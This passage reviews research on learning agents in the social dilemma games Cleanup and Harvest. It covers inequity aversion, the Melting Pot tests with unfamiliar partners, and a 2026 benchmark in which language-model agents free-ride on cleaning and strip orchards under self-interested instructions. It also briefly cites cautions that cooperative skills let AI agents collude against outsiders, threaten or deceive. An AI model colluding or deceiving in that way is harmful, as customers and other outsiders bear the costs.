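In Cleanup with five agents, this produced a return of 1,353, and each agent ate about a fifth of the apples. The agents also split the cleaning fairly evenly. The two lowest earners did 51% of it, compared with 40% under an equal split.

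Among the versions that the researchers selected for total return, a group of purely benevolent learners scored highest, at 1,530. Each learner saw the others' true rewards and gained whenever they rose. The inequity-averse group's total was about 12% lower. But the benevolent group had split into eaters and cleaners. Its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing, while the poorest inequity-averse agent earned about 250.

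These results do not establish that estimated rewards are better than real ones. With five agents, the look-ahead may explain the new learner's whole advantage, because it doubled the return and the retrained 2018 learner did not have one. It cannot explain the result with seven agents, where the new learner earned 1,069 without it and 1,006 with it, while the 2018 learner earned 345. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that exact rewards make every comparison too sharp in a large group, but they did not test this directly.

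### Two opposite results in Harvest

In Harvest, the retrained 2018 learner ended with an average return of −1,935, while selfish learners earned 211. Only the fining beam can make the total negative. Each hit subtracts 51 points, so the average episode must have contained at least 38 hits.

The 95% confidence interval is very wide, at plus or minus 4,576 over eight runs, which suggests that heavy fighting in a few runs caused most of the loss. But practically no group harvested well, even in the other runs. The paper reports a Nash welfare (a kind of geometric mean of the agents' returns that counts negative returns as zero) of 0.2, with little variation between runs, compared with 30 for selfish learners.

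This is the opposite of what Hughes and colleagues found, but the two experiments differed in many ways.

| | Hughes and colleagues | Mohamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | More apples eaten and a lasting orchard, with heavy losses to fines | Little harvesting, and fights in some runs |
| Algorithm | A3C | PPO |
| Agents | 5 | 7 |
| Inequity-averse agents | 1 was enough | All 7 |
| View | 15-by-15 window | Whole map |
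| Others' smoothed rewards | Visible to each agent while it acts | Used only to calculate the learning reward |
| Training length | Not given in the text | 5 million steps |
| Weights | Envy 5, guilt 0.05 | Chosen by tuning on three runs |

The fines were the same in both. With so many other differences, neither result refutes the other.

The number of envious agents seems a likely cause. A single envious agent in a group of five can police the others, but when all seven agents are envious, any agent that gets ahead could be attacked by the other six. Crowding may also matter. In the later study, with nine agents in Harvest, nearly every learner with a social preference ended far below zero, including the benevolent one, at −2,268. Inequity aversion did worst, at −12,818.

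However, a group made up entirely of inequity-averse agents can succeed in Harvest. *Fairness over Equality* reports that ten deep Q-learning agents with an envy weight of 3 and a guilt weight of 0.05 did better than selfish learners. Their beam removed its target for 25 steps but cost nobody any points, so fights could not create huge losses, and each removal gave the apples some time to regrow. The 50-point fine is therefore another plausible cause of failure.

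Two smaller results are less favourable to inequity aversion. In the Harvest test by Wei and colleagues, a pair of inequity-averse agents earned 0.43 per step and a selfish pair earned 0.49, but each figure comes from a single run. Mohamed and colleagues' own estimate-based learner, which had a weaker envy weight, avoided the collapse and earned 271. However, a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward earned 302, so this result is not evidence that inequity aversion helped.

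### Unequal pay

In all these experiments, every agent received the same reward for an apple. *Fairness over Equality* instead gave five of the ten Harvest agents a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other five 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the poorer agents stopped moving and the richer ones collected the remaining apples.

Under the paper's settings, the envy penalty can be large even when all agents behave the same way. If all ten agents each eat an apple at the same moment, a poorer agent gains 0.5 but falls 1 behind each of the five richer agents. With an envy weight of 3, its penalty is 3/9 × 5 × 1, or about 1.7, on that step, and about 15 in total before the smoothed rewards fade.

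Even so, the formula gives the poorer agent a reason to eat, because eating nothing would put it further behind. Standing still was therefore probably not its best policy. More likely, it stood still because a large penalty, mostly outside its control, obscured the small reward from an apple and left it with little to learn from.

The paper's main remedy is to compare each agent with its own record. It replaces the smoothed reward e with

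ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values that the agent's smoothed reward has reached so far. Suppose a poorer agent's smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 2 and is now 1, while a richer agent's has ranged from 0 to 6 and is now 3. Both have a normalised score of 0.5, so neither feels envy or guilt.

With this change, both types of agent harvested actively and fired less. The new version also multiplied the social weights by 4 for poorer agents and by 6 for richer ones, and limited what agents knew about each other. Normalisation may therefore account for only part of the improvement.

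Normalisation also changes what counts as fair. The formula treats two agents with the same score as equals, even when one has three times the other's income. That makes sense for detecting who is over-picking, but less sense for modelling a dislike of unequal payoffs as such, which is what Fehr and Schmidt described.

### Can agents do without each other's rewards?

Another objection is that the 2018 agents need to know every other agent's exact reward. A researcher who runs the whole simulation can easily supply this, but Mohamed and colleagues point out that autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers would have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

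In *Fairness over Equality*, agents get normalised scores only from the agents they can see, who share their own scores and the latest ones they have for agents out of view. This removes the need for a central source of information, but every agent still has to report its own score honestly.

Estimating rewards avoids such reports but requires other information. During training, each agent in Mohamed and colleagues' method receives all the others' observations and actions, although it needs only its own observations afterward. The method also works best when the same events reward all agents equally, because each agent can then reliably estimate the others' rewards from its own experience.

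To test a milder case, the researchers made apples worth 2 points to two of the five Cleanup agents. The estimate-based learner still divided the apples almost equally, which left those two with about twice the income of the others. Learners that saw the true rewards did not correct for the difference either. The method therefore did no harm here, but the test provides little evidence about agents that want entirely different things.

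When the agents' view was restricted to the 15-by-15 window used in 2018, the inequity-averse learner that had produced such even results in Cleanup earned nothing. Giving the agents a memory restored the return to only about 400. The reward estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards.

The look-ahead caused the failure. An agent had to judge another's prospects from a small window on a part of the map that it might never have seen from that position, and guilt then made it react to leads that did not exist. Removing the look-ahead raised the return from zero to 111. Agents that knew the true rewards also earned nothing when the researchers added the look-ahead, whereas the ordinary 2018 learner earned 573 with the same window.

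With the smaller window, the benevolent learner that used the estimates directly in its policy update, leaving the reward unchanged, still earned about 1,280, as much as it had with the full map. So agents can learn to cooperate without access to each other's rewards, even with a limited view. The objection still applies to inequity aversion, because the version that did best without true rewards depended on seeing the whole map.

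## Cooperative AI, Melting Pot and language-model agents, 2020 to 2026

Most earlier experiments tested agents in the same groups they had trained in. A group that keeps its river clean in training may stop when a stranger joins. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere took up this problem in a 2020 research agenda and a 2021 test suite, Melting Pot. By 2026, researchers were also using new versions of Cleanup and Harvest to test language models, which had not been trained in the games.

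### A research agenda for cooperation

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a field of research to help people and machines find ways of improving their joint welfare. Several of them had worked on the 2018 experiments. They name four capabilities that cooperation depends on:

- Understanding means predicting what others will do, often from what they want and believe. Two researchers who would both gain from a joint project may miss the chance if one misjudges the other's interests.
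- Communication lets players coordinate. In a Stag Hunt, a player who announces "stag" gives the other a good reason to hunt stag too.
- Commitment makes promises and threats believable. In a Prisoner's Dilemma talk alone achieves nothing, but if one player can bind itself to cooperate only if the other does, the other's best choice is to cooperate.
- Institutions are shared rules, from informal norms to courts, that change what it pays each individual to do.

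They also argue that the field should study games of mixed motives, in which players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. If two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. Yet machine learning had concentrated on pure conflict, as in chess, Go and two-player poker. In a rough count of citations to multi-agent research, 10–15% of those from machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% of those from economics papers. Games of pure common interest are not enough either, because they raise no problems of trust or deception. The count of 144 games does not show how often each type occurs in life, but the argument for studying mixed motives hardly depends on that frequency.

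Games like Cleanup have a modest place in this agenda. Dafoe and colleagues discuss them in relation to norms, and describe gridworld games as the state of the art for studying how norms emerge among learning agents. They call for algorithms that can carry norms over to new circumstances and partners.

Social preferences fit the Cooperative AI agenda less easily, because Dafoe and colleagues take agents' fundamental preferences as given. They leave changing those preferences to AI alignment research, which tries to make a machine pursue what its user intends. Inequity aversion changes the reward an agent learns from, so on a strict reading it falls outside the field. It fits better as a training aid for agents whose underlying goal is still to collect apples. The 2018 finding that penalties stop working when they are delayed supports that view.

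The agenda also gives three cautions. Cooperation can harm outsiders, as when sellers collude to raise prices. Skills that help agents cooperate, such as understanding others and making credible commitments, also help them threaten and deceive. Finally, cooperation often depends on punishment, so it may be hard to train one without the other. In Harvest, for example, agents in the 2017 and 2018 studies preserved their orchards by shooting or fining each other.

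Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argue that when everyone gets better at coercion the gains largely cancel out, whereas gains in cooperation add up. They acknowledge that the strength of this argument depends on the social context, including who gains the skill.

### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

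Agents that train together adapt to one another's habits, so their training scores do not measure how well they would work with others they did not train with. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and does not know whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars must cope with human drivers and rival companies' cars, and traffic must still flow if every car behaves as they do.

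Building a new game for every test would take a great deal of work. Melting Pot instead keeps the game and changes the players, because the other players are part of the environment an agent faces. A test has five steps:

1. The designers supply a substrate, which is a game's map, objects and rules without any players. Researchers may train agents in it for as long as they like, by any method.
2. Training produces a focal population, the agents under test.
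3. The designers separately train a background population of bots. They reward some bots for a particular behaviour, such as cleaning, and give others a script that switches between learned behaviours.
4. A scenario places agents from both populations in the substrate. In resident mode the focal agents are in the majority, and in visitor mode the bots are. The focal agents have never met these bots.
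5. Everyone plays without further training. The score is the average return of the focal agents, and the bots' rewards do not count towards it.

In another test, called universalization, copies of one focal agent fill every player slot. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

The designers draw each focal player independently, so a group cannot rely on a fixed division of labour. If two of seven trained agents do all the cleaning in Cleanup, four draws will include neither cleaner about 26% of the time, since (5/7)⁴ ≈ 0.26. The 2018 groups in which two of five agents did the cleaning would have the same problem.

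During tests, agents also cannot observe the other players' rewards. The inequity-averse agents of 2018 would therefore lose information their policies used, because they observed everyone's smoothed rewards while playing. Later versions that need those rewards only during training would not have this problem.

### One Cleanup scenario

Melting Pot's Cleanup has seven players, and its beam removes a player for 50 steps instead of imposing a fine. In one resident-mode scenario, four focal agents join three bots that eat apples and never clean. Among the agents that Leibo and colleagues tested were two versions of V-MPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. One learned from its own reward and the other from the group's average reward. Their average returns in this scenario and three other conditions were:

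| Players | Own reward | Group reward |
|---|---|---|
| The seven agents that trained together | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Four focal agents and three free-riding bots | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Three focal agents and four bots that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Seven copies of one focal agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |

The group-reward agents lost 85% of their training return when the free-riding bots joined. Part of the loss must come from the bots eating apples without doing any work. But the return was even lower with seven copies of one agent and no free-riders, probably because some agents had specialised in cleaning and others in eating. A group of copies would then either do no cleaning and have no apples, or clean and leave the apples uneaten.

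To compare games with different kinds of reward, Leibo and colleagues rescaled the returns so that the worst agent in each scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. They intended the best agent to be an "exploiter", trained selfishly in the test scenario. In the scenario with three free-riders, however, the exploiter also earned 0.0. The group-reward V-MPO agents did best there, so their poor return of 28.4 becomes a score of 1. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that rescaled scores look artificially high in such cases, so it is safer to read the raw returns.

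### What the baselines showed

The first Melting Pot suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Melting Pot 2.0 has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, and it lets players in the same game have different roles. For each suite, the researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms, using an own-reward and a group-reward version of each.

On average, the group-reward agents did worse than the selfish ones. A common reward made it hard for them to learn which of their own actions helped, a problem that SocialJax later found in Cleanup. In some games they had also learned only to cooperate, so bots that defected could exploit them. In Cleanup, though, only group-reward agents learned to do clearly better than agents that moved at random. In the 2022 results, group-reward agents also did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Harvest on an open map.

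In the first suite's open Harvest, the benefit of training on group reward depended on the other players. Sixteen V-MPO agents trained on group reward earned an average of 65.7 each, while selfish ones earned 16.3. The selfish agents did worse than random movers, which earned 30.0 because they harvested too inefficiently to strip the orchard. When two aggressive, greedy bots replaced two of the sixteen, the group-reward agents' average return fell to 24.5. With six such bots it was 13.4, slightly less than the 15.9 that selfish agents earned alongside six bots.

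These results are better evidence about the tests than about which algorithm is best. V-MPO led the first ranking, but a simpler actor-critic method led the second, probably because the researchers had added a component that rescales rewards during learning. Agapiou and colleagues describe their figures as a rough guide to standard methods. Neither set of baselines included inequity-averse agents, so the results do not show whether guilt or envy would help agents cooperate with strangers.

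### Language models with hidden rules

A language model can play these games without training if a program describes the scene in words and turns the model's reply into a move. Mosquera and colleagues (2025) evaluated such agents in Melting Pot. *OpenSocialJax*, released in October 2026, is the most detailed test in Cleanup and Harvest, and it also hides some of the rules.

In its version of Cleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Agents have to turn dark waste into medium, medium into light, and light into clean water. They make tools by picking up two parts in the right order. Only seven of the 16 possible pairs work, and agents must find out by trial which pair does what. There are 57,657,600 ways to assign the seven effects to the pairs. In the new Harvest, an apple's value and regrowth speed depend on its colour and ripeness, in ways the agents have to discover. An orchard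 patch stripped of all its apples still stays bare.

Five agents play in each team. They can see only part of the map and cannot talk to each other. An episode consists of five trials of up to 400 steps, with the same map and hidden rules throughout. Between trials an agent keeps a record of the rules it has discovered, summaries of earlier trials and a short list of lessons it has written for itself. The researchers tested eight models, first in teams of five copies of the same model, with three episodes per model in each game:

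- three closed models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna;
- five open ones, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B.

Experience helped a good deal at first. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 teams took 157 steps to eat their first apple in the first trial and an average of 47 in later trials. Most other teams also improved from the first trial to the second, but several then declined.

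### Fewer cleaners, empty orchards

To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, the researchers calculated an effective number of cleaners,

1 / Σᵢ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste tiles cleared. It is 5 if all five agents clear the same number and 1 if one agent clears them all. If two agents clear 40% each and a third clears the remaining 20%, it is about 2.8.

This number fell across the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, which seems to have been slow to master the tools. A fall can mean either free-riding or a sensible division of labour, so the total amount of cleaning also matters. Between the second and fifth trials, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B teams kept their cleaning high, and their returns held steady or rose. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash teams cleaned noticeably less and earned less, which looks like free-riding.

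The agents' notes support that reading. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent recorded that it had eaten 39 apples without going near the river. Another agent in the same trial had cleared 49 tiles and eaten nothing. An agent that never cleans but still sees a good harvest can easily conclude that harvesting alone was responsible.

In Harvest, every team exhausted the orchard before the end of every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 teams made it last much longer than the other teams did, but their orchards also died sooner after the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all their agents noted that restraint brought no benefit because the other agents, all copies of the same model, would take the apples anyway.

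Claude Opus 5.5 earned 13.5 points per agent in Harvest, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the rest. Only part of this lead reflects restraint, because its agents also ate more of their apples at the most valuable stage, earning 0.84 points per apple against 0.73 for GPT-6-Sol. At those rates, Claude Opus 5.5's agents ate about 16 apples each and GPT-6-Sol's about 14. About half of the lead over GPT-6-Sol therefore came from better timing, which would help an agent playing alone just as much.

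### One cooperator among four other models

The researchers then formed mixed teams of five models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and all the open models except Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-4B. In Cleanup, the Claude agent's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. The models that cleaned least gained the most, while the Claude agent earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies.

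The researchers conclude that one cooperative agent can sustain the public good to its own detriment. That fairly describes the outcome, but the agent had some help, since its notes from one episode record three other agents lightening or clearing waste. Its cleaning also need not have been generous, because in this version of Cleanup even a selfish agent has reason to clean if nobody else does.

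In Harvest, the mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as the less successful single-model teams had. The Claude agent's return fell to the other agents' level, and it stopped leaving apples to regrow. It wrote in one note, "Apples held back mostly go to others." This fits the game's Schelling diagram, in which defecting yields a higher return than cooperating no matter how many others cooperate.

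In 2018, by contrast, one envious agent in a group of five could protect an orchard. It could impose a 50-point penalty, and its neighbours had a long training period to learn from these penalties. The beam in the new game only sends a player back to its starting area and freezes it for 12 steps. A Claude agent noted that hitting the greediest player once or twice had not stopped that player.

The evidence from these tests is still limited. Three episodes per game cover only three of the millions of possible rule sets. The models also ran with different settings, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had its reasoning mode switched off, so small differences between models mean little. The tested agents improved only by keeping records and notes, and the results may not hold for agents trained in these games. The tested agents also had no way to make agreements, although the researchers suggest adding communication.

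### Reading a score

The average score in Melting Pot measures how well agents do for themselves among unfamiliar agents, which requires cooperation in some scenarios and exploitation in others. When three focal agents join four bots that clean the river, the designers consider it right for the focal agents to eat while the bots clean. Selfish V-MPO agents earned 280.5 this way, after earning nothing in training. In a Prisoner's Dilemma scenario with bots that always cooperate, selfish A3C agents earned 30.9 by exploiting them, while group-reward agents earned 5.7.

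The bots' own returns help to tell these cases apart. On average, bots earned more alongside group-reward agents than alongside selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this measure may indicate how agents would affect people, though the indication is weak because the bots are much simpler than people. For one version of Harvest, the designers needed bots that would share an orchard with a trusted partner, but they did not know how to train bots to trust. Instead, they penalised the bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. An agent that does well with such a bot has found a way to work with a reliable neighbour without having to build trust.

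A low score is also ambiguous. Melting Pot's first suite left out language, and the agents in *OpenSocialJax* could not talk or sign contracts, so two of the four capabilities in the 2020 agenda, communication and commitment, had little chance to help. The language models' instructions also said that only the apples each agent ate itself would count, so an agent that left the cleaning to others was pursuing the goal it had been given. The same model might behave differently if its instructions asked it to care about the group.

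Everyone affected by what happens in Cleanup or Harvest is a player, so cooperation that raises the collective return harms no one outside the game. Firms that cooperate to keep prices high also raise their collective return, but their customers pay more. Dafoe and colleagues caution about this kind of collusion, and neither game can test for it.
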